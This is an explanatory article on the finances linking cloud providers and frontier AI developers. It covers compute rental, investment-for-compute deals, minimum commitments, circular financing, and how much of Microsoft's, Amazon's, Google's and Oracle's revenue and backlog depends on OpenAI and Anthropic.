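# Do cloud providers profit from the AI race whoever wins?

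## What do cloud providers sell to AI developers, and what is the claim about racing?

Cloud providers own data centers and rent out the computing power in them over the internet. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, operate at global scale, and analysts call them hyperscalers. Most of their cloud customers are ordinary businesses that run websites or databases. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), these conventional services probably still bring in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue, though the companies publish no formal split between AI and other services.

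In the last few years, frontier developers have become very large customers of cloud providers. These are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They need enormous amounts of compute, meaning computing power that comes mostly from specialized AI chips, and they rent most of it. The cloud providers they rent from also build their own AI models, and some own shares in the developers.

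Some people suspect that the hyperscalers make money from an AI race whoever wins, and so have a reason to keep it going. Racing here means that developers spend more and move faster than they otherwise would because their rivals are doing so. Judging this claim requires knowing what the providers sell, who buys it, and how the money comes back to them.

### What a developer rents

A developer that rents compute pays for chips, the buildings that power and cool them, and the fast networks that let thousands of them work as one machine. Many of the chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. The chips use so much electricity that the parties often measure deals in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Small customers commonly pay by the GPU-hour, with separate charges for storage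 and network traffic, while frontier developers sign multi-year contracts.

They use the capacity for two kinds of work. Training builds a model: a very large group of chips adjusts the same model together, exchanging results at every step, so one slow link or one slow group of chips holds up the rest. Inference runs the finished model for users. Each request needs far fewer chips, and a developer can spread requests over many sites, but demand follows the users' working day. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic ran short of capacity in the hours when Europe and America were both at work, and made usage in those hours count for more against subscribers' limits. (A REIT is a company that owns property and rents it out.)

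SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged in February 2026 with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and acquired its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) adds that the mixture of chips made it hard to train Grok there, so xAI moved the work to a newer site and left much of Colossus 1 idle. Anthropic rented most of Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month.

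The most obvious reason AI developers rent computing from cloud providers is cost. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent roughly twice its revenue on computing in the first six months of 2025, citing the company's prospectus (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public). A company spending that much can hardly pay up front for land, power lines, buildings and chips as well. Renting replaces that upfront expense with a monthly bill and gives the developer access to buildings that already have power. It is also the usual way to get access to chips that the cloud companies design themselves.

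Anthropic would still rent compute as it moves away from the hyperscalers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partner companies secure the real estate, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

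### Who builds, who rents, who does both

Amazon, Microsoft and Google build AI models and rent compute to competing developers. Google trains Gemini and supplies Anthropic with TPUs. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI soon after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI became a key customer of its cloud (DW, *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment*, 2026). In November 2025 Microsoft signed up Anthropic as a customer too. In its prospectus, Anthropic called its relationship with the three companies "multifaceted and complex" and warned that they might put their own compute needs ahead of Anthropic's.

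Oracle mainly rents out computing capacity, as do neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose business is renting out AI chips. These firms have no frontier model of their own to protect, so they depend much more directly on rental income. Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and Nebius, sells them chips, and rents cloud capacity back from them.

SpaceX is harder to classify because it builds Grok but also rents computing power to two of Grok's rivals, Anthropic and Google. Google, which itself rents computing power to Anthropic, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that this rent now makes up more than half of SpaceX's income. That may change, since Musk has called the Anthropic arrangement short-term, and either side can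 cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds data centers mainly for its own models and products. Unlike the cloud providers, it has vast amounts of compute but has so far had little rental income to gain from a race among other AI developers.

### Four ways to earn from a developer

Cloud providers get the most cash from AI developers by renting them computing power. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion.

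A provider that owns part of a developer also gains when the developer's value rises. Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners from the share sale of Anthropic, which investors had last valued at $965 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes they would hold after the sale. At 14.7%, every $100 billion added to Anthropic's value is worth about $14.7 billion to Amazon, at least on paper. These shares are non-voting, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the class as belonging mainly to "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google therefore share in the gains without an ordinary vote on how fast the company moves.

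*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a loop in which a hyperscaler invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on that hyperscaler's compute, and the larger models this pays for justify a higher valuation at the next funding round. The paper goes too far when it describes the hyperscaler as declaring the valuation itself. Venture capital firms have also bought into Anthropic, and a price that outside investors pay is not one the hyperscaler simply made up. But the core of the argument holds, because the same provider can gain from one developer through both compute sales and the rising value of its shares.

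The third source of income is a commission. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run online marketplaces where business customers can buy a developer's models on their cloud bill. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays Reuters' reading of a confidential draft of the prospectus: about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47% of the total, went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the two kept some $351 million, about 16 cents of each dollar. The share of sales made through the clouds was 11% in 2023 and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), 48% in the first half of 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the clouds' portion as a selling cost, so its reported revenue is higher than it would be if it left the commission out.

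Finally, a provider can use a developer's models to improve its own products. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the Anthropic deal, he said "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other", which Goldman (2025), in *The ‘loopification’ of AI is making me dizzy*, compared to a nursery rhyme about going round in circles. People outside the companies can't estimate this benefit well, but it would show up as higher sales of office software, or as a bank renewing its cloud contract because the models it wants are already there. Anthropic also told investors that its suppliers might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", which would benefit them beyond the fees they charge.

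### Commitments, backlog and capital spending

A cloud provider signs a contract several years before it collects the rent, and it has to do a lot of construction in between. Three terms in company accounts distinguish these stages.

A minimum commitment is an amount that a customer must pay over the life of a contract whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it falls short (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic's own customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). So if demand for AI weakens, the developer takes the first loss, and the provider loses money only if the developer can no longer pay.

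Backlog is the total of contracted sales that a provider has not yet delivered, which companies report as remaining performance obligations. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of about $578 billion on 30 September 2026. Backlog becomes revenue only as the provider builds each block of capacity, connects the power and hands it over. Anthropic, for example, can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver.

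Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, for instance the price of a hall full of GPUs that Microsoft must buy before Anthropic pays any rent on it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simple test of whether such spending pays off in a given year:

$$\text{AI revenue}_t \;\geq\; \frac{\text{CapEx}_t}{L} + \text{Opex}_t + rK_t$$

The first term on the right spreads the capital spending over the equipment's useful life, *L* years. The second is the year's running cost, including power, staff and maintenance. The last is the cost of capital, which is the return *r* that lenders and shareholders require on the money invested, *K*.

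How long the chips stay useful matters most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider spends $30 billion on a site that costs $3 billion a year to run, and its investors want an 8% annual return. If the chips last six years, the site must bring in $10.4 billion a year: $5 billion to recover the initial spending, $3 billion for running costs and $2.4 billion for investors. If newer chips make them obsolete after three years, the site must bring in $15.4 billion a year. Rent that was profitable over six years may then produce a loss, even with the same tenant.

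The same paper calls much of this spending defensive. A hyperscaler that does not build may lose business customers and developers to one that does. This complicates the idea that hyperscalers simply collect money from AI developers who are racing, because the hyperscalers may be racing too.

### Three claims inside one question

"Do cloud providers profit from the AI race whoever wins?" sounds like a single question. It contains three claims:

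1. A provider sells to several of the contenders.
2. It earns about the same whichever of them wins.
3. It earns more when they race harder.

Each of the three claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. A neocloud with one large tenant may do very well while the race lasts and collapse if that tenant loses. Amazon could rent computing capacity to every AI developer and still have a strong interest in who wins, because it owns part of Anthropic.

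Contracts can show whether a provider sells to several competing AI developers, and for some providers the answer is already fairly clear. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* sorts the industry into two blocs, Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. If these blocs were exclusive, each hyperscaler would back only one developer, but Microsoft's contract with Anthropic and SpaceX's rental business both cross them. The amounts are harder to establish than the parties. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google's and Amazon's filings included their arrangements with Anthropic, its two biggest, only within larger totals.

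Showing that a provider earns the same whichever developer wins would require comparing its four sources of income if OpenAI pulls ahead, if Anthropic does, and if the provider's own model does. Nobody can observe all of these outcomes. Rental income might barely change if the winner rents from the same provider, but the value of the provider's shares in developers would change a lot. A developer rich enough to arrange its own data centers, as Anthropic has begun to do, might also send a shrinking part of its spending to the hyperscalers just when it has the most to spend.

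The claim about racing is the hardest of the three to test and the most important for policy, since only a provider that gains from the racing itself has a financial reason to want more of it. Harder racing brings in more rent, but it also requires more capital spending and may shorten the useful life of the chips, so the evidence has to concern profit after those costs. It also has to show that rivalry caused the extra spending, because customer demand fills data centers too, and the two look much the same from outside. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 illustrates the problem. In Alderson's account, the company was running out of capacity because paying users wanted more of Claude than it could serve, and it could not simply ration them because they could switch to Google or OpenAI. User demand would have sent Anthropic looking for chips even without rivals, and we cannot tell from the contract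 how much of the $1.25 billion a month was due to rivalry.

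## How do investment-for-compute deals work?

In an investment-for-compute deal, a supplier of compute invests in a developer that commits to buy compute from it. Anthropic has such deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. All three own shares in Anthropic, and Google and Amazon have agreed to invest more if it meets certain conditions. By contrast, Anthropic simply pays SpaceX by the month to use the chips in Colossus 1.

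Outsiders knew such deals mostly from press releases until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026. It amended the prospectus three times in November and issued the final version on 19 November. The first version came with 33 exhibits, including several of the financing contracts. Anthropic blacked out large parts of them, including the price of a block of chips, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Even so, anyone can now read much of what Anthropic owes its suppliers and what they have promised in return.

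### What Anthropic owes

Each of the three large cloud contracts sets a minimum commitment.

| Supplier | Signed | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1 billion |

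The dates come from Sean, who used the 2 November amendment. Two of the totals rose while Anthropic was preparing the sale. Google's minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October prospectus and $121.3 billion a week later. Microsoft's was $44.9 billion until the final prospectus, where Cape Fear Advisors found the higher figure.

If Anthropic has used only $90 billion of Amazon's computing by April 2036, it will owe Amazon the remaining $20 billion of its minimum, subject to some adjustments and exceptions in the contract. Google's contract has the same rule. Microsoft's minimum is also due "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus.

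Anthropic can cancel blocks that Microsoft fails to deliver. Otherwise, it can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It cannot leave just because it needs less compute than it expected or another cloud has become cheaper.

These minimums make up less than a third of what Anthropic has signed for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion from the amendment of 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That total excludes further capacity on Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic has agreed to buy from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for it, depending on how much capacity arrives and at what price. The three minimums therefore understate what Google in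 particular may collect.

### What Google and Amazon put in

Google's further investment in Anthropic depends on Anthropic's revenue. Under an agreement from March 2026, Google bought about $10.0 billion of preferred shares (shares that rank ahead of ordinary ones if a company is sold or wound up) and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. According to Zinner, Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months must reach set targets, and Anthropic must meet conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties. Google can delay the funding that depends on the revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that it had beaten such targets before, and by the end of June it had not requested any of the additional money.

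The same agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, at the public price. Google used this option in full in November, which cuts what Anthropic can still request by up to $10 billion. Rijo puts the revenue-linked funding at $30 billion, which may include this option.

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. EconoTimes found in Amazon's quarterly report that it also bought $5 billion of preferred shares twice in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $18 billion. The companies had announced the 2026 investment and a compute deal together. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on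 up to 5 gigawatts of capacity.

About $15 billion of Amazon's promised investment remains, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. Unlike Google's payments, which depend on Anthropic's sales to all customers, Amazon's depend on capacity that Amazon itself supplies, so its investment and cloud sales rise together.

Outsiders can't judge how demanding these terms are because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the units in which the contract measures capacity. If the targets were far below current sales, Google's $20 billion would be almost unconditional, but if Anthropic could reach them only by growing very fast, they would give it a reason to do so.

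### Shares without votes

Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold non-voting shares, called Class N, that earn the same as the shares the public can buy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. If Google sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares, so the lack of votes may not lower their price much.

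The contracts also cap each investor's ownership, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, though either company can waive its own cap. Any investment that would take a company over its cap stays an interest-free loan until there is room to convert it into shares.

The Amazon cap has large effects because Amazon's early loans to Anthropic have become so valuable. When Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, $6.2 billion of Amazon's notes had not yet converted. Those notes convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, or $3.37 a share, so at the sale price they were worth about $152.8 billion. Amazon chose not to waive its cap, so the notes converted into only about 293 million shares at the offering. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares convert at the end of each quarter as room opens up under the cap.

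Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon now holds 14.6% of Anthropic's shares despite a 12% cap. The contract probably measures the cap against a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not issued. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16 billion shares, but only 13.2 billion are outstanding. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

Amazon has an unusual way to recover money it lent Anthropic through notes that never convert. Amazon also owes Anthropic money, for instance when it collects payments from customers who buy Claude through its marketplace. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to "set off" the debts by keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements and reducing the loan by the same amount.

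At $83 a share, Amazon would have little reason to want repayment, since the shares are worth about 25 times the loan. The right would matter if Anthropic ran short of cash, because other lenders would have to wait for their money while Amazon would already hold some of what it was owed.

### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is older, and part of the early money came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, instead of cash. OpenAI could spend those credits only on Microsoft's computers, so that part of the investment was a sale of computing that OpenAI paid for with a share of its business.

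As part of its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a running count of compute contracts. That is more than five times Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft, but the two commitments may not be equally firm. OpenAI has filed no prospectus, and AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so the $250 billion may or may not be a minimum that OpenAI must pay whatever happens.

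Microsoft also had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud until the two companies ended that arrangement in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, Microsoft kept a 27% stake, its position as OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, though other clouds can now license it too. Microsoft's share price fell about 3% on the news, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly.

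Until then, Microsoft and OpenAI had also paid each other shares of revenue. According to PPC Land, Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a 20% share, but only up to an undisclosed cap, and the payments are guaranteed only to 2030. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The new wording also seems to remove a clause in the original deal that would have ended the exclusivity if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, which is hard to measure.

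Amazon's 2026 deal with OpenAI is structured much like its deal with Anthropic. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. It already had a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, and GeekWire reported that the two companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years.

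*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* relays the conditions GeekWire found in documents it reviewed. Amazon pays the $35 billion if OpenAI meets undisclosed conditions or goes public before 2029. If the cloud partnership ends first, Amazon no longer has to invest whatever is left. If OpenAI left Amazon's cloud, it would therefore lose a source of capital, on top of whatever it owed under the cloud contract.

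Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, explained the investment by predicting that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners". By then, Amazon had been an investor in Anthropic for more than two years.

### Following $1 billion through the accounts

In a hypothetical deal, a cloud provider pays $1 billion in cash for new shares in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the provider's compute within a year. To supply that compute, the provider pays $300 million for power, staff and maintenance, and the chips and buildings it bought earlier depreciate by $450 million.

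| Step | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider buys shares | Cash falls by $1 billion; it holds shares worth $1 billion | Cash rises by $1 billion; existing owners now have a smaller share |
| Developer buys compute | Cash rises by $1 billion; it books $1 billion of revenue | Cash falls by $1 billion; it books $1 billion of costs |
| Provider runs the site | It books $750 million of costs, $300 million of them in cash | No entry |
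| End of the year | Profit of $250 million, cash down $300 million, shares still held | Loss of $1 billion, before any sales to its own customers |

Buying shares does not count as an expense, because the provider has exchanged one asset for another. The $1 billion it invested therefore does not reduce its profit, but adds to its revenue when it comes back as payment for compute. Since the cash has returned, the provider has in effect swapped $750 million worth of electricity, labour and equipment for shares priced at $1 billion.

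Whether that was a good trade depends on what the shares end up being worth. If they rise to $2 billion, the provider is $1.25 billion ahead. If they become worthless, it has lost $750 million. Its cloud business will still have reported a healthy year, because the provider records the loss separately, as a fall in the value of an investment, perhaps several years later.

Whether a developer can keep buying compute without new investment depends on its sales. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a compute bill of $9.9 billion, or about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, a developer would take in $1.7 billion from the compute in the example and could pay for the next year's compute out of sales, though it would also have to cover salaries and other costs. A developer with few customers would need more investment, from the same investor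 or a new one.

Some deals replace cash payments with debt. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent. Rijo found that the contract rules out any payment of this money in cash. Broadcom adds interest to what Anthropic owes at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach. At 9%, a $1 billion rent bill left unpaid for five years grows to about $1.56 billion.

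Outside lenders, rather than the provider or the developer, often pay for the equipment at the start. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that a long lease attracts these lenders because the developer promises to pay rent, and the chips and buildings serve as security if it stops paying. Lenders still have to decide whether a young company will keep paying for years. Google and Broadcom, which both gain when more TPU systems go into use, help address that risk.

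Real money is harder to follow than the invented billion in the example, because a deal should appear in both companies' accounts but often only one company names the other. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. Google's parent company, for example, refers to "a private company" instead of naming Anthropic.

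Amazon does name Anthropic, so the same notes can be found in both companies' accounts. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some gap is normal because Amazon holds the notes and Anthropic owes them, but Cape Fear Advisors could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion. The public price then settled above both estimates.

When the notes rise in value, Amazon gains and Anthropic records a loss. Anthropic has promised to hand over a fixed number of shares, so the debt it records grows as those shares become more valuable. This produced a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although no cash left the company. Amazon records its gains on the notes outside ordinary profit. It valued its whole stake, including preferred shares, at $238.7 billion, up from the roughly $74 billion that Fortune found in Amazon's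 spring filing.

### What "circular financing" means

Circular financing usually means a deal in which a supplier's investment in a customer returns to the supplier as sales. The invented billion is a pure case. Such deals make the provider's accounts harder to interpret. Normally, $1 billion of sales is evidence that a customer thought the product worth $1 billion of its own money, but in a circular deal it is evidence that the provider was willing to take shares in exchange for the product, which is a weaker sign of demand.

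The share price and the compute price can also both be inflated so that they offset each other. Suppose the shares and the compute are each worth $800 million. If the provider pays $1 billion for the shares and charges $1 billion for the compute, neither side loses anything, but the provider reports $200 million of extra revenue and the developer gets a higher valuation. Outsiders cannot rule this out for the compute, because Anthropic withheld the prices. They can check some of the share prices. Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to seven of its suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at $83 each, the same price the public paid at the time (Anthropic, 2026).

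The label does not prove that the revenue is fake or that nobody else wants the product. In the example, the chips ran, the power company was paid, and the developer ended the year with a trained model or a year of service to its users. Ojha argues in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic's usage limits result from real customer demand, which cloud providers did not have to invent. Anthropic's usage in the first quarter of 2026 was 80 times that of a year earlier.

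The ratio of revenue to compute costs is better evidence than usage of whether customers are funding a company's compute, because a company can grow very fast by selling too cheaply. In early 2025 Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on compute, so at least half of the bill had to come from investors, some of which were its suppliers. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue more than covered its compute costs, so "circular" is a less fair description of its spending now than it was in 2025.

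Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic and the $15 billion it may still add equal 30% of the $110.0 billion Anthropic must spend with it. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI equals 36% of their $138 billion in contracts. Over the full term, then, most of the money has to come from somewhere else. But the investment comes early and the spending is spread over eight to ten years, so a provider can be paying for much of its own revenue in the first years of a contract. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon put $10 billion into Anthropic, nearly as much as the $11.0 billion that Anthropic's minimum spending averages in a year.

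Money an AI company raises elsewhere may also come from other suppliers. In November, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion from the public and from suppliers that invested at the same time, with the suppliers providing 22%. OpenAI's $110 billion round came from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Amazon's share will be 45% once it has paid in full. Both Amazon and Nvidia sell to OpenAI or to the clouds it rents from. A similar test of whether OpenAI's customers now cover its compute bill would require quarterly accounts, which Anthropic has published but OpenAI has not.

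## How much cloud revenue depends on frontier AI developers?

OpenAI has not published quarterly accounts, but it is a large enough customer to show up in Microsoft's. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and another $10 billion in the next three months, about 11% of its total revenue for that quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, points out that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft's revenue from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licences and Surface computers.

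Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is the money OpenAI pays it. This excludes what other businesses pay for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, even when Copilot runs on OpenAI's models. It also excludes changes in the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which affect profit but not revenue. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that the stake added about $0.2 billion to net income in the quarter to September 2026 and reduced it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

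OpenAI pays Microsoft to use Azure and also gives it 20% of its revenue, and either payment could count towards the total. The Azure payments are almost certainly the larger part. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Cape Fear Advisors analysed, and a fifth of that is $2.6 billion. Even if OpenAI's sales had doubled by mid-2026, its revenue share would account for only about $5 billion of the $24.1 billion.

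Microsoft depends on OpenAI more for growth than for total revenue. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, or roughly $4.3 billion a quarter. Microsoft's total revenue in the September quarter was $92.3 billion, up about $14.7 billion in a year. If OpenAI's quarterly payments to Microsoft rose from roughly $4.3 billion to $10 billion over the same period, they made up nearly two-fifths of that increase.

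OpenAI accounts for an even larger share of Microsoft's AI business. *Around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of the company's filings that produced the 70% figure. If the $24.1 billion from OpenAI was 70% of the total, Microsoft earned about $34 billion from AI in the year to June, including about $10 billion from other customers.

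### Amazon, Google and Oracle

There is no public figure for how much of Amazon's or Google's cloud revenue comes from frontier AI developers. American accounting rules require a company to report any single customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue. But the threshold applies to the whole company's revenue, which includes retail sales at Amazon and search advertising at Google. A developer could therefore be one of the largest customers of either cloud and still fall well below 10%.

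IEEE ComSoc's *Merry-go-round of dog chasing his tail* (2026), a post on an engineering society's technology blog, estimates that AI startups account for 6% to 8% of current revenue at AWS (Amazon's cloud business), 12% to 15% at Google Cloud and 15% to 18% at Azure. Based on early 2026 sales, that is about $2.3 billion to $3.0 billion a quarter for AWS and $2.4 billion to $3.0 billion for Google Cloud.

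These percentages deserve little weight. The post doesn't show how they were calculated, and it uses a $240 billion backlog for Google, which had already reported more than $460 billion. The Azure range also looks too low now. OpenAI's $10 billion is about 16% of Microsoft's total cloud revenue of $63.9 billion. That total includes online Office subscriptions as well as Azure, so OpenAI's share of Azure alone must be higher.

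Anthropic's own spending is a better check on the blog's estimates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. Of that, $5.6 billion fell in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The blog's estimates for Amazon and Google add up to at least $4.7 billion a quarter. Even if Anthropic had spent its entire $3.3 billion with those two companies, the other $1.4 billion would have had to come from other AI companies. It may have, because OpenAI also rents from Amazon and the Google estimate covers more than forty smaller developers, but the estimates were probably not too low for that quarter.

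By the third quarter Anthropic's compute bill had reached $9.9 billion. Of this, $5.0 billion paid for short-term rentals, which cost Anthropic far more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's rent to SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, leaving about $6.2 billion for all other suppliers combined.

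Anthropic would have supplied about 16% of AWS's quarterly sales at the early-2026 rate if Amazon had received all of the $6.2 billion, or about 31% of Google Cloud's if Google had received it all. These are upper limits, and at most one could be reached because the same dollar can't go to both companies. Both clouds have also grown since the spring, which would lower the percentages.

Amazon and Google also earn commissions when their customers buy Claude through them. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, quotes The Information, a technology news site, as reporting that at the end of 2025 Anthropic expected cloud providers to keep nearly $2 billion in 2026 and another $6 billion in 2027. They had kept about $351 million in 2025. These commissions are small beside the rent, but they cost the providers little to earn.

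Oracle has the largest single contract, a five-year deal with OpenAI worth $300 billion, which averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI cannot be paying anything near that yet, so nearly all of Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is still to come. The Information reported that OpenAI planned to spend around $45 billion on servers in 2026, up from about $17 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI (2026) puts the commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. That is $11 billion to $12.5 billion in an average quarter, and Microsoft received $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's spending is rising through the year, so it probably spent more than the average that quarter, but Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave would still have shared only a few billion dollars.

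### What the backlog adds

In May 2026 The Information reported that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic made up over half of the roughly $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It also gave the share as "around half" in the same article, so the figure is approximate. The share can be recalculated from the contracts themselves and the newest backlog available for each company.

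| Provider | Backlog | Contracts with the two developers | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI $250 billion, Anthropic $47.2 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $578 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI $138 billion, Anthropic $110.0 billion | 43% |
| Google | $460 billion (March 2026) | Anthropic $200 billion, according to The Information | 43% |
| Oracle | $455 billion (late 2025) | OpenAI $300 billion | 66% |

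Each share is the contract's original value divided by the provider's backlog. It is slightly too high where the provider has already delivered some of the capacity, and too low if the provider has other contracts with the same developer. Together, the two developers' contracts make up about 48% of the four providers' combined backlog, which agrees with The Information's figure.

Anthropic accounts for about 19% of Amazon's $578 billion backlog and OpenAI for about 24%. In May their combined share was around half. The backlog was then $364 billion, plus a $100 billion deal with Anthropic from April. That total has since grown by more than $100 billion, and neither developer has announced another contract with Amazon of that size, so other customers probably supplied much of the growth.

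Microsoft's backlog rose by 73% in a year, or about $286 billion. Over the same twelve months, OpenAI and Anthropic signed commitments to Microsoft worth $297 billion. Microsoft has already delivered some of what they ordered, and it also signed and delivered many other contracts. Even so, its backlog would hardly have grown without the two developers.

### Why backlog is weaker evidence than revenue

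OpenAI's 11% share of Microsoft's revenue looks modest next to the backlog figures, partly because customers buy in different ways. A shop that runs its website on Azure can pay each month for what it uses, and its future payments aren't counted in the backlog because it hasn't committed to them. Frontier developers sign contracts that last for years, so they make up much more of the backlog than of sales, and would even if ordinary customers kept spending as before.

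A backlog also combines many years of revenue. Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment to Amazon runs to 2036, and at its current pace OpenAI would need more than six years to use up $250 billion of Azure services. The provider still has to build most of the capacity before it can charge customers for it.

Press figures for these contracts can be much larger than what the developer must pay. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the deal, reported that Anthropic planned to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Anthropic's prospectus gives a minimum of $121.3 billion over a little more than seven years. Using that minimum lowers Anthropic's share of Google's backlog from 43% to 26%. The two sums may cover different things, since Anthropic also leases about $161 billion of systems built on Google's chips through Broadcom (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money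 & Mo' Problems"*). Outsiders can't tell how much of that money Google counts in its backlog.

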